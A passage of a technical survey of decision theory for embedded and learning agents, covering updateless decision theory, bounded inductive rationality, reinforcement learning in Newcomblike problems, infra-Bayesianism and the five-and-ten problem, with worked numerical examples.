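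The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. Then for every policy that includes rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same behaviour without any rewriting and has the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self.

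UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose that an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, the expected payoff is $10q for green and $5(1 − q) for red, so it presses red if q is below one third. A second theorem shows that an agent using UDT 1.0 has no incentive to rewrite itself if it never fails to coordinate in this way, but nearly all of the result follows from that assumption.

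The paper's third theorem comes closer to what Demski and colleagues want. The agent does not know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the UDT 1.0 rule. But the theorem needs five assumptions. One allows each act of self-modification to change only a single later response. Another requires the agent to value its future best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A fourth theorem is a variant with slightly different assumptions.

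The paper has only conjectures about agents that are uncertain about mathematics, but it suggests what an answer to the problem of choosing f might look like. In its example, Omega uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely at the start. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays up to $100 on tails, depending on whether the agent would have handed over the $10. Before the real toss, the agent sees some practice tosses. The probability of heads given those tosses is h.

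In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. Paying then has an expected value of $100(1 − h) − $10h, which is positive only if h is below 10/11, so the agent should use the evidence to decide. In the other version, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The chance of tails, averaged over all biases, is one half. Deciding to pay after a given set of tosses therefore changes the expected payoff by $50 − $10h, multiplied by the probability of those tosses. Since h is at most 1, this change is always positive, and the agent should pay whatever the tosses show.

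So an updateless agent with a good prior should ignore exactly the information that Omega ignores. If an inductor could reason the same way about mathematical facts, it would not need an arbitrary f. Demski and colleagues list some conditions that might make this possible, including an unpublished modification of logical induction by Sam Eisenstat. They also say it is not yet clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

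A commenter on one of Demski's 2024 posts had already argued that updateless agents probably would rewrite themselves. In the commenter's example, a person's decision about how to program an AI may be correlated mostly with other people's decisions, while the AI's choice a thousand years later is correlated mostly with other AIs' choices. The earlier agent might not want the later one to act on correlations that the earlier agent does not share. Demski replied that such results always depend on assumptions, and that a suitable fairness assumption would exclude this case. The commenter agreed, but considered that a big assumption to make about the real world.

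### Revising the prior

Another approach lets the agent revise the prior it uses to judge policies. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider agents that have never thought of some important possibility. When an open-minded agent thinks of one, it works out what prior it should have had at the start and follows the best policy according to that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent still judges its policies from a prior for the start, not from its current beliefs.

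The main example is a game of chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice responds. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will go straight whatever it does. A crazy one always goes straight. Alice's utility is −10 if they crash, −1 if she swerves when the predictor goes straight, and 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves. At first she has not thought of crazy predictors, so she plans never to swerve. Then she sees the predictor go straight and realizes that it may be crazy. If her revised prior assigns this a probability c, never swerving has an expected value of −10c, and swerving when the predictor goes straight has an expected value of −1, so she should swerve if c is above one tenth.

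A normal predictor can take advantage of this. It goes straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. If she refused to reconsider, the normal predictor would not exploit her, but she would crash into any crazy one. So an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer following the best policy and leave uncertainty about mathematics for later work.

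Demski extended the idea to ordinary learning in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, or the same digit of pi. An agent that sticks to its prior pays forever. In another example, an agent's prior gave a 50 per cent chance to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. If the reward is large enough, this agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even after it has learned that it does not live among the lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds.

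Demski's proposed remedy, "Eventual Learning", closely resembles policy selection. At time t, the agent follows updateless decision theory using the beliefs it had, or would have had, at some earlier time, which also advances without limit as t grows. The agent eventually takes every fact into account, so at some point it stops paying Omega when the requests all concern the same coin. Demski wants it to keep paying when each request involves a new coin, which requires the earlier time to lag far enough behind t. He offered Eventual Learning to show what is wrong with a fixed prior and did not claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

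The post also sketches an alternative that treats the choice as a bargain between possible worlds. Suppose that Omega will ask for $100 five times over a single coin toss, and that the agent has $500. In what he calls a toy analysis, Demski chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds. Two payments give $20,500 × $300 = 6,150,000, and three give $30,500 × $200 = 6,100,000, so the agent pays twice.

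Several readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that updateless decision theory was at fault. One pointed out that any Bayesian agent will behave oddly if its prior gives a high probability to a strange god. Another argued that worlds that punish a given action might cancel out worlds that reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he did not expect everything to cancel. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence, but it does not specify which changes to allow.

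One commenter on the 2024 post proposed that an agent should keep to its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience, using a standard that compares what it has earned with what it could have earned. The commenter believed that this standard implies something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

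## Learning only from payoffs actually received

Every rule so far requires the agent to estimate what some other strategy would earn. The agent gets this estimate from a system of logical counterfactuals in average decision theory, from embedders in asymptotic decision theory, and from the conditional expectations of an early inductor in policy selection. A simpler agent could record its own choices and the payoff that followed each one, without estimating payoffs for the options it passed over.

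### Repeating what has paid well

An agent can observe only the payoff of the action it took, so after taking one box in Newcomb's problem, it can't check what taking both would have brought. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, points out that the agent can still follow the law of effect from psychology and do whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that an agent that learns this way ends up acting on evidential decision theory.

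Suppose that an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with an accurate predictor, and tries each option in five of the first ten rounds. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 every time and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box from then on. If the predictor were right only 99 per cent of the time, the average payoffs would tend to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the values that evidential decision theory assigns. The average payoff over the rounds in which the agent took an action is an estimate of the expected payoff given that action, which evidential decision theory maximises. (Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove.) A causal decision theorist would object that the agent gave up $1,000 each time it took one box. That may be so, but the agent learns only from the payoffs it receives, so the forgone $1,000 doesn't affect its averages.

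The predictor must also foresee the trial choices. If it can't, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, as it did for the agent that learned from random trials in the simulated-predictor problem.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes another weakness of the law of effect, which arises when rounds differ. Suppose half the rounds offer a choice between $20 and $40, and the other half a choice between $60 and $90. The agent tests the rule "take the larger amount" only in the poor rounds, where it earns $40. It tests a second rule, "take the smallest amount above $50, or the larger amount if there is none", only in the rich rounds, where it earns $60. The second rule has the better record, although it earns $30 less in every rich round than the first rule would.

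Assigning the trials at random would remove the bias, as it does in medicine. But Oesterheld and colleagues do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on randomness that nothing in the environment can predict, and every deterministic schedule of tests is biased for some sequence of problems. They instead pair each rule with a forecast, made before each round, of what it will earn. "Take the larger amount" can be paired with forecasts of $40 in poor rounds and $90 in rich ones. Both forecasts are correct, so the timing of the tests cannot count against the rule.

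### Promises, tests and estimates

In this theory, the agent chooses from a finite set of options in each round and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory defines rewards only for the options the agent chooses. The agent also states an estimate e_t of the reward it will get. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward h_t in each round. The agent considers some class of hypotheses, usually all those computable within a given time limit.

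Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

limsup (T → ∞) of (1/T) · Σ (e_t − r_t) ≤ 0

where the sum runs over t = 1 to T. The second condition concerns hypotheses that the agent rejects, meaning that they promise more than its own estimate (h_t > e_t). It may reject a hypothesis finitely often without giving any reason. If it does so infinitely often, there must be a set M of test rounds, in which the agent took the recommended option, and the hypothesis must have a bad record on those tests. The record up to round T is

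l_T = Σ (r_t − h_t), over the test rounds t in M up to T

and it has to fall without limit along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A single test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent has to test such a hypothesis infinitely often.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses, and can avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. To meet both conditions, the agent must expect at least as much as any hypothesis whose recommendations earn what it promises, and then earn what it expects.

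In the repeated Newcomb's problem, let $1,000,000 be a reward of 1 and $1,000 a reward of 0.001. Every test of the hypothesis "take one box, and promise 1" yields the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Its average reward must then tend to 1, so the share of rounds in which it takes both boxes must tend to 0.

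The general theorem covers any sequence in which each round t has an option that is sure to give a reward of at least L_t if the agent takes it. If an efficient program can identify that option and compute L_t, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of the L_t. The minimum L_t doesn't have to hold in rounds where the agent takes a different option.

That restriction lets the theory handle problems in which no agent could be right about every option. Suppose one option pays ½, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would know which option it was going to take and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. A BRIA takes the first option, with its guaranteed ½, in almost every round.

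In hindsight, though, the second option would have paid 1 each time. Learning theory commonly asks that an agent's average external regret tend to zero, where external regret is its shortfall against a fixed strategy with the environment's past moves held as they were. No deterministic agent can satisfy this here. Oesterheld and colleagues also think it is the wrong thing to ask for. In one of their versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p finds that one box is worth ¼ + p/2 and that both are worth p/4 more. Always taking one box earns ¾ with a regret of ¼, and always taking both earns ¼ with no regret, so minimising regret means choosing the policy that earns least. (Policy regret, which allows the environment to react to the fixed strategy, does not have this fault.)

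### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and in each round the agent holds an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
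3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Each hypothesis receives an allowance. In round n, for example, the ith hypothesis might get 1/(n · i²).

Over infinitely many rounds, this allowance adds up to an unlimited amount for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis stopped winning, its balance would eventually cover any promise in full, and it would then win as soon as it promised more than all the others. If the agent still rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, that hypothesis's balance must be below 1 each time. Since its total allowance is unlimited, it can only have lost the money on its tests, so its record has fallen without limit, as the second condition requires.

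The first condition holds because the allowances shrink. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so the total by which winning bids exceed rewards is at most the total of the allowances. The agent hands out about 1.64/n in round n, which adds up to about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, so its average overestimate over those rounds is at most about 0.012.

The construction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Some excess is unavoidable, because if the agent were no slower than its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and would reject it whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1.

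### Digits of pi as lotteries

A BRIA values lotteries sensibly because a hypothesis that recommends a lottery ticket can promise slightly less than the ticket's average payout. Suppose that in each round one option pays a random reward, drawn independently, with a mean μ_t that an efficient program can compute. Consider the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises μ_t − ε for some small ε. By the law of large numbers, its record rises on any infinite series of tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. Since ε can be as small as we like, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of the μ_t, with probability 1.

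Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for rewards that are fully determined but hard to predict. They call a sequence random with means μ_t if nobody with a given amount of computing time can pick out rounds in advance whose average reward differs from the average of their means. (A further theorem, for rewards of 0 or 1 with a mean of ½, uses a different definition of randomness, based on whether an efficient betting scheme can win unlimited money.)

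In one example, one option in round t pays the binary digit of pi at position 2^t, and the other pays a known amount x_t. If x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, a BRIA learns to bet on the digit when the alternative is 0.3 and to take the 0.6 otherwise, so it averages 0.55 per round. This assumes that the digits behave like coin tosses, which nobody has proved. The agent must also be unable to predict the digits, because it decides when to test each hypothesis. If it could compute them, it might test the bet only in rounds where the digit is 0, and the bet would look worthless.

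### What two such agents do in a game

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other. Each player has a maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed move. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin values, there is provably a pair of BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as we like. Conversely, any BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses ends up with at least its maximin value.

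Two agents can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.2. Both agents estimate 0.4 in every round and cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests every hypothesis that promises it more than 0.4, while the other defects. The tester gets at most 0.2, so each test lowers the hypothesis's record by more than 0.2. For example, a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 loses 0.8 per test. Both agents average at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than they estimate, so both satisfy the definition.

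A BRIA tries to maximise only the present round's reward, so the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games, that players cooperate now to benefit in later rounds, does not apply. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast it with learners that minimise regret, which necessarily end up defecting. However, the proof designs the two agents as a pair and coordinates their test rounds so that every test of defection is punished. It shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but so is a pattern that gives each player barely more than 0.2. The proof does not establish which pattern two separately designed agents would reach.

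### Learners that put a value on each action

Standard reinforcement learning reaches the opposite answer in Newcomb's problem, at least in the version that Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their learners estimate the value of each action in each state from the rewards received, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The environment can respond both to the action a learner takes and to its policy, which here means the probabilities with which it chooses each action. A predictor knows these probabilities but not which action the learner will draw.

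In this version of the problem, an agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and otherwise takes both boxes. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the other box always contains 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one box | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
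| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Always taking one box is the best policy. But at every value of p, the learner finds that taking both yields 5 more, so it moves towards p = 0 and ends up with a payoff of 5.

Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner's policy can converge only to a ratifiable one, provided that the learner eventually takes only the actions it values most and that its estimates become accurate. If the policy were not ratifiable, the learner would come to estimate that another action was better and would change its policy. In their Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so it is the only one the learner can converge to.

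A learner that stops exploring may miss this. Its estimates only need to be accurate for the actions it keeps taking, and the theorem then requires only that those actions have equal rewards. Any policy that always makes the same move meets that requirement, including always taking one box.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but learners don't always reach one. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the traveller's probabilities, goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Escaping is worth 10 and dying 0. The only ratifiable policy, also the best, is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5. A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, except for occasional exploration, never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. Learners whose probabilities change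 smoothly with their estimates can do better. In simulations of a variant where the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, they reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Even smooth learners fail in a three-action game that Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem. Its only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time, but near that policy, the actions the learner takes more often have higher expected rewards. With probabilities of 34.3, 33.3 and 32.3 per cent, for example, their formula gives expected rewards of about 2.05, 1.99 and 1.96. The learner therefore drifts away from the ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on exploration and learning rates, the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

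The result conflicts with Oesterheld's because the two assume different predictors. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees each individual choice with some fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and a learner that assigns values to single actions takes one box. In their own version, the predictor knows the probability of each choice. They consider this more realistic for AI, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. Their main example is a self-driving car. People cut in front of cars they know to be cautious, but a trial in which the car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days won't detect this, because other drivers don't know which days those are.

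### Planning for the worst case against a predictor

A different approach lets the agent learn about the predictor explicitly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for environments too complicated to appear among the agent's hypotheses, as Kosoy explains in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), and for environments that simulate the agent and treat it according to what it will do (an earlier episode, AXRP, 2021). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what will happen, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

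*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this to Omega. The agent's hypothesis leaves open which policy Omega has forecast. If the agent acts against the forecast, the resulting course of events is contradictory, and the hypothesis assigns it zero loss. A mistaken forecast therefore can't be the worst case once the agent's actions have contradicted it. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

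Here regret is the shortfall against the policy that would have done best given that Omega reacts to it. So a learning agent that considers this hypothesis can keep its regret low in the repeated problem only by converging to taking one box. It remains to determine when low regret is achievable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds for a very general class of hypotheses. The bounds differ, but they are close enough to determine which classes an agent can learn with power-law regret. In two standard learning problems, they improve on the best earlier bounds, ignoring the computation the agent needs. According to the announcement, *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory*, the algorithm behind the upper bound forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does and then acts on them.

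Some problems cannot be solved by learning. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two possible worlds in which the agent's first move sends it to heaven or hell forever. The move that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no policy has low regret in both, and the theory excludes such traps.

The method also fails when a payoff depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. An agent resolved to do so could still find the box empty because Omega wrongly forecast that it wouldn't. The agent never sees the second box full, so nothing it does contradicts the forecast. It can guarantee itself at most $1,000, with or without the resolution.

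### Predicting returns without a model of the world

Reinforcement learning includes both methods that learn how the environment works and model-free methods, which learn only how much reward follows from each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the first proof that a model-free agent can do nearly as well as possible in a very general class of environments. At each step, the agent, called Universal AI with Q-Induction, predicts the total reward over its next H steps for every available action, with later rewards counting for less. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores, which it does at a small rate. It learns the true total only H steps later, so it records these totals in its history at intervals of at least H steps.

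For any ε above zero, Kim and Lee choose the settings so that, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best achievable. If ε is 0.1 and each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, their conditions give an exploration rate of at most 0.1 per cent, predictions 66 steps ahead and intervals of at least 104 steps.

Kim and Lee first show that the predictions become accurate for the agent's own behaviour. The agent then almost always takes the best next action, given how it will behave afterwards. That could still leave it far from the best overall policy, so they bound the total shortfall at each step by that step's error plus the discounted total shortfall at the next step. Applying the bound repeatedly shrinks the last term towards zero and leaves only the small single-step errors.

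Kim and Lee mainly assume that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of its own future rewards. This is hard to satisfy, because those rewards depend on the agent's policy, which depends on its hypotheses. The known way to satisfy it uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The agent must also learn from the results of its own policy. If it learns from the history of another policy, it finds out which actions lead to high rewards when that policy chooses the later actions. Kim and Lee prove that the agent can then fall short.

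Unlike a BRIA, this agent takes later rounds into account. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the opaque box is full only if the agent took one box in the previous round, it takes one box, giving up $1,000 now for $1,000,000 in the next round. A BRIA has to cover the hypothesis "take both, and promise $1,000 plus whatever the last choice put in the opaque box". Taking both boxes always yields the promised amount, so the BRIA does so almost every time and averages $1,000. But the environments in Kim and Lee's theorem respond only to the history and the present action, so they can't contain a predictor that reads the agent's policy.

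### Omega asks an agent that knows the digit

In Omega's game, paying is always followed by a loss, and the $10,000 arrives only in odd rounds, when the agent makes no choice. An agent that applies the law of effect to its answers will therefore learn to refuse, which is also what evidential decision theory recommends once the agent knows the digit.

The definition of a BRIA implies that it refuses too. Consider a hypothesis that recommends refusing in even rounds and promises $0 there, and that promises Omega's upcoming payment in odd rounds. If an efficient program can work out Omega's payments, this hypothesis always keeps its promises, so the agent's long-run average must be at least as high as the average promise. The agent receives exactly what the hypothesis promises in odd rounds, but $100 less in each even round in which it pays. The share of rounds in which it pays must therefore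 tend to zero. An agent that always paid would average $4,950, but the hypothesis would promise an average of $5,000, because its promises include Omega's $10,000 but not the agent's $100 payments. If Omega's forecasts match what the agent does when asked, the BRIA averages about $0.

The same agent does well if it must accept or decline the whole arrangement before it can compute the digit. Accepting is then a lottery with a mean of $4,950, and the theorem on pseudo-random rewards implies that the agent averages at least that much. In a footnote, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, but do not develop, the idea that an auction in which hypotheses bid for combinations of decisions could optimise across rounds. A hypothesis might then bid for the even and odd rounds together.

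The learners that Bell and colleagues study can represent Omega's game exactly, since Omega's payment in odd rounds may depend on the probability that the agent pays in even rounds. But in an even round, refusing is worth $100 more than paying under every policy, so refusing is the only ratifiable policy. If such a learner converges and never stops exploring, it refuses. It could settle on paying only if it stopped exploring before learning that refusing costs less.

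Infra-Bayesian agents pay when the parity is random. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a scale on which gaining $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1. On this scale, the worst-case expected loss is 0.5 for a policy of paying and about 0.99 for a policy of refusing. The agent chooses its response to both outcomes in advance, so seeing the parity doesn't change what it does. It also pays when the parity is that of a digit of pi, as long as its hypothesis treats the digits like coin tosses. If the hypothesis already specifies the digit, the agent refuses when the digit is even. When the digit is odd, Omega's forecast is about a request that never comes, so being willing to pay doesn't guarantee the agent the $10,000, as with the transparent boxes. As in policy selection, whether the agent pays depends on what is still unsettled when it chooses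 its policy.

Kim and Lee's theorem applies only if Omega judges the agent by its past conduct. Suppose that Omega pays in odd rounds if the agent paid the last time it was asked. A patient agent that knows the digits pays whenever the next digit is odd, because paying $100 now earns it $10,000 in the next round. If the next digit is even, Omega will ask again before it pays, so the agent refuses. The agent pays to build a reputation, a motive the original problem rules out by making the encounter the last.

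An agent that learns only from the payoffs it receives could still learn to pay if it assigned values to whole policies instead of single answers. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners of this kind, and more recent methods that predict a policy's reward from a description of the policy, though they leave open how practical those would be. For example, an agent might commit to paying for 1,000 rounds and then to refusing for the next 1,000, and find that paying averaged about $4,950 per round and refusing averaged nothing. This works if Omega's forecasts track the policy currently being tried, and if the agent can complete a long trial of every policy it wants to compare.

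## How to tell what another strategy would have earned

Average decision theory compares strategies by what each would have earned, and Demski assumes that the agent can get these figures from LC, his hypothetical system of logical counterfactuals. This assumption makes convergence easy to prove, but the agent has no protection if LC is wrong. If LC put the average for "refuse" at $6,000 per round in Omega's game, the agent would prefer it to "pay", which averages $4,950. It would keep refusing and earning nothing, because the rule never compares LC's figures with the payoffs the agent receives.

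The rival proposals have other sources for such figures, and each source is reliable in some problems and misleading in others.

### Suppositions that contradict mathematics

A deterministic program gives only one output on a given problem. If it outputs "refuse", the statement that it outputs "pay" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles still seem sensible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example that if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then internet encryption would fail. That conditional would still seem right even if someone proved that P and NP differ.

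Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that suited decision theory, and they explain why two attempts fall short. One uses graphs. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A causal graph has separate nodes for the two actions, so changing the agent's action doesn't change the probability p that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. A logical graph adds a node for the program that both players run. Changing that node changes both actions, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

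The hard part is drawing the logical graph, because somebody has to recognise that the two players run the same program, even if one copy is in another programming language. Imperfect copies are harder still. If the opponent does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, the right graph makes cooperating worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, but no general procedure produces that graph. Nobody knows how a change to one program should affect another that is merely correlated with it. Demski's supposition A := B raises the same questions. A predictor that runs the agent's code should clearly forecast B's choices, but it's unclear whether the forecast should change if the predictor has only studied similar agents.

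The other attempt has the agent search for a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that taking action a leads to outcome o, starting with the best outcomes. Against an identical program, it finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. But suppose we use the same search to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low, when High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. We can prove from the axioms that this program doesn't output Med, so we can also prove "if it outputs Med, it gets 3". A search that considers Med before High will return Med as the best action.

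This error cannot occur when the agent is the program doing the search. If the axioms proved that the agent would not take some action, they would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take it, or another action with an equally good proof. Taking it would contradict the original proof, so any proof the agent acts on must be genuine. This argument does not work for average decision theory, because by round n the agent can compute which strategies it followed in earlier rounds and so disprove the assumption that it acted like B in all of them.

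Work on updateless agents had not closed this gap by 2025, when *Understanding Trust* still offered only conjectures about mathematical uncertainty.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with a logical inductor might try to avoid counterpossibles by using conditional expectations. It would estimate its utility given each action and take the action with the higher estimate. Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem is about the simplest case in which this fails. The agent takes $5 or $10, and its utility is

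U_n = A_n / 10

so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The agent takes the 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is greater than E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise takes the 10. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, this agent ends up always taking the 5.

In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to place conditional bets built from ordinary shares. For example, to bet that the 10 is worth only 0.01, the trader sells a share that pays U_n if the agent takes the 10 and nothing otherwise, and buys a hundredth of a share that pays $1 if the agent takes the 10. At the trader's own prices, the sale and the purchase cancel, so the bet costs nothing to place. If the agent took the 10, the trader would pay out $1 and receive 1 cent. If the agent takes the 5, neither share pays anything.

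The trader holds the estimate for the 5 at about 0.5 and the estimate for the 10 near zero, so the agent takes the 5. The trader never loses money, because its bets about the 5 are accurate and its bets about the 10 are void. A rival who knows that the 10 is worth 1 can bet against the trader, but void bets don't pay the rival either, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price.

One commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested funding traders to bet that each action has at least some small probability, so that the agent always starts out thinking it might take either. The reply was that the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to this. Another commenter noted that a modified inductor would solve this example if it assigned probability 1 to everything already proved and respected simple logical consequences, because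 "If the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" has a very short proof. But agents need inductors mainly for problems in which they can't prove such statements in time, so this remedy is of limited use.

Garrabrant's result shows only that at least one inductor goes wrong in this way. The commenter who gave that reply defended looking at the worst case on the grounds that the behaviour of a market of traders is hard to analyse precisely.

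### Exploration that nobody foresees

Exploration forces the trader to settle its bets. Garrabrant's exploring agent takes the 5 if P_n(A_n = 5) is below a small threshold ε, and takes the 10 if P_n(A_n = 10) is below ε. Otherwise it compares the conditional expectations as before. So if the market's probability that the agent takes the 10 falls below ε, the agent takes it and the trader loses heavily. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent converges to taking the 10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

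An agent that explores must occasionally do things that may be disastrous. Garrabrant considered another difficulty more serious, and he illustrated it with the utility

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

The agent now gets a large reward if its own inductor predicts that it will take the 5. This is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent.

| Inductor's probability that the agent takes the 5 | Utility of taking the 5 | Utility of taking the 10 |
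|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.110 |

An agent that predictably takes the 5 earns 0.105, and one that predictably takes the 10 earns 0.010. But for any given forecast, taking the 10 earns 0.005 more than taking the 5. As in the simulated-predictor problem, the inductor cannot predict the agent's trials, so the trials only compare the two actions under the same forecast.

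Suppose the agent starts by taking the 5 in 99 per cent of rounds. It earns 0.104 when it takes the 5 and 0.109 when it takes the 10, so it begins to take the 10 more often. As it does, the forecast for the 5 falls and both actions earn less, but the 10 still earns more than the 5. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent ends up earning about 0.011 per round, roughly a tenth of what it earned at the start.

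The agent's estimates may all be accurate here, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, where a false estimate misled it. But they only cover what happens when it takes the 10 unexpectedly, and it needs to know what would happen if it were an agent that takes the 10. The same problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful program that tries to imitate the agent. Random defections increase the agent's utility because the imitator doesn't predict them, so the agent learns to defect and the imitator learns to expect it.

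If a stronger predictor made the forecast and foresaw every trial, trying the 5 would earn 0.105 and trying the 10 would earn 0.010, so the agent would learn to take the 5.

### One problem, many functional forms

The designer of a decision problem can treat it as a function that takes an agent and returns its utility, and can run it with different agents to see what each earns. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that most of our intuitions about what would have happened come from this outside view. An agent inside the problem has no such function, because its program and the forecast of its behaviour are already fixed.

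A designer could also write down more than one function for the same events. Let p be the actual forecast in the example above, and let [a = 5] be 1 if the action a is 5 and 0 otherwise. Two candidates are

F(a) = (a + 100 · [a = 5]) / 1000

G(a) = (a + 100 · p) / 1000

F changes the forecast along with the action, while G keeps the forecast fixed, like the two embedders in the simulated-predictor problem. Under F, the 5 is worth 0.105 and the 10 is worth 0.010. Under G, the 10 is always worth 0.005 more than the 5. If the agent reliably takes the 10, p is close to zero and both functions correctly give about 0.010 for taking the 10, so the agent's ordinary payoffs can't show which function is right.

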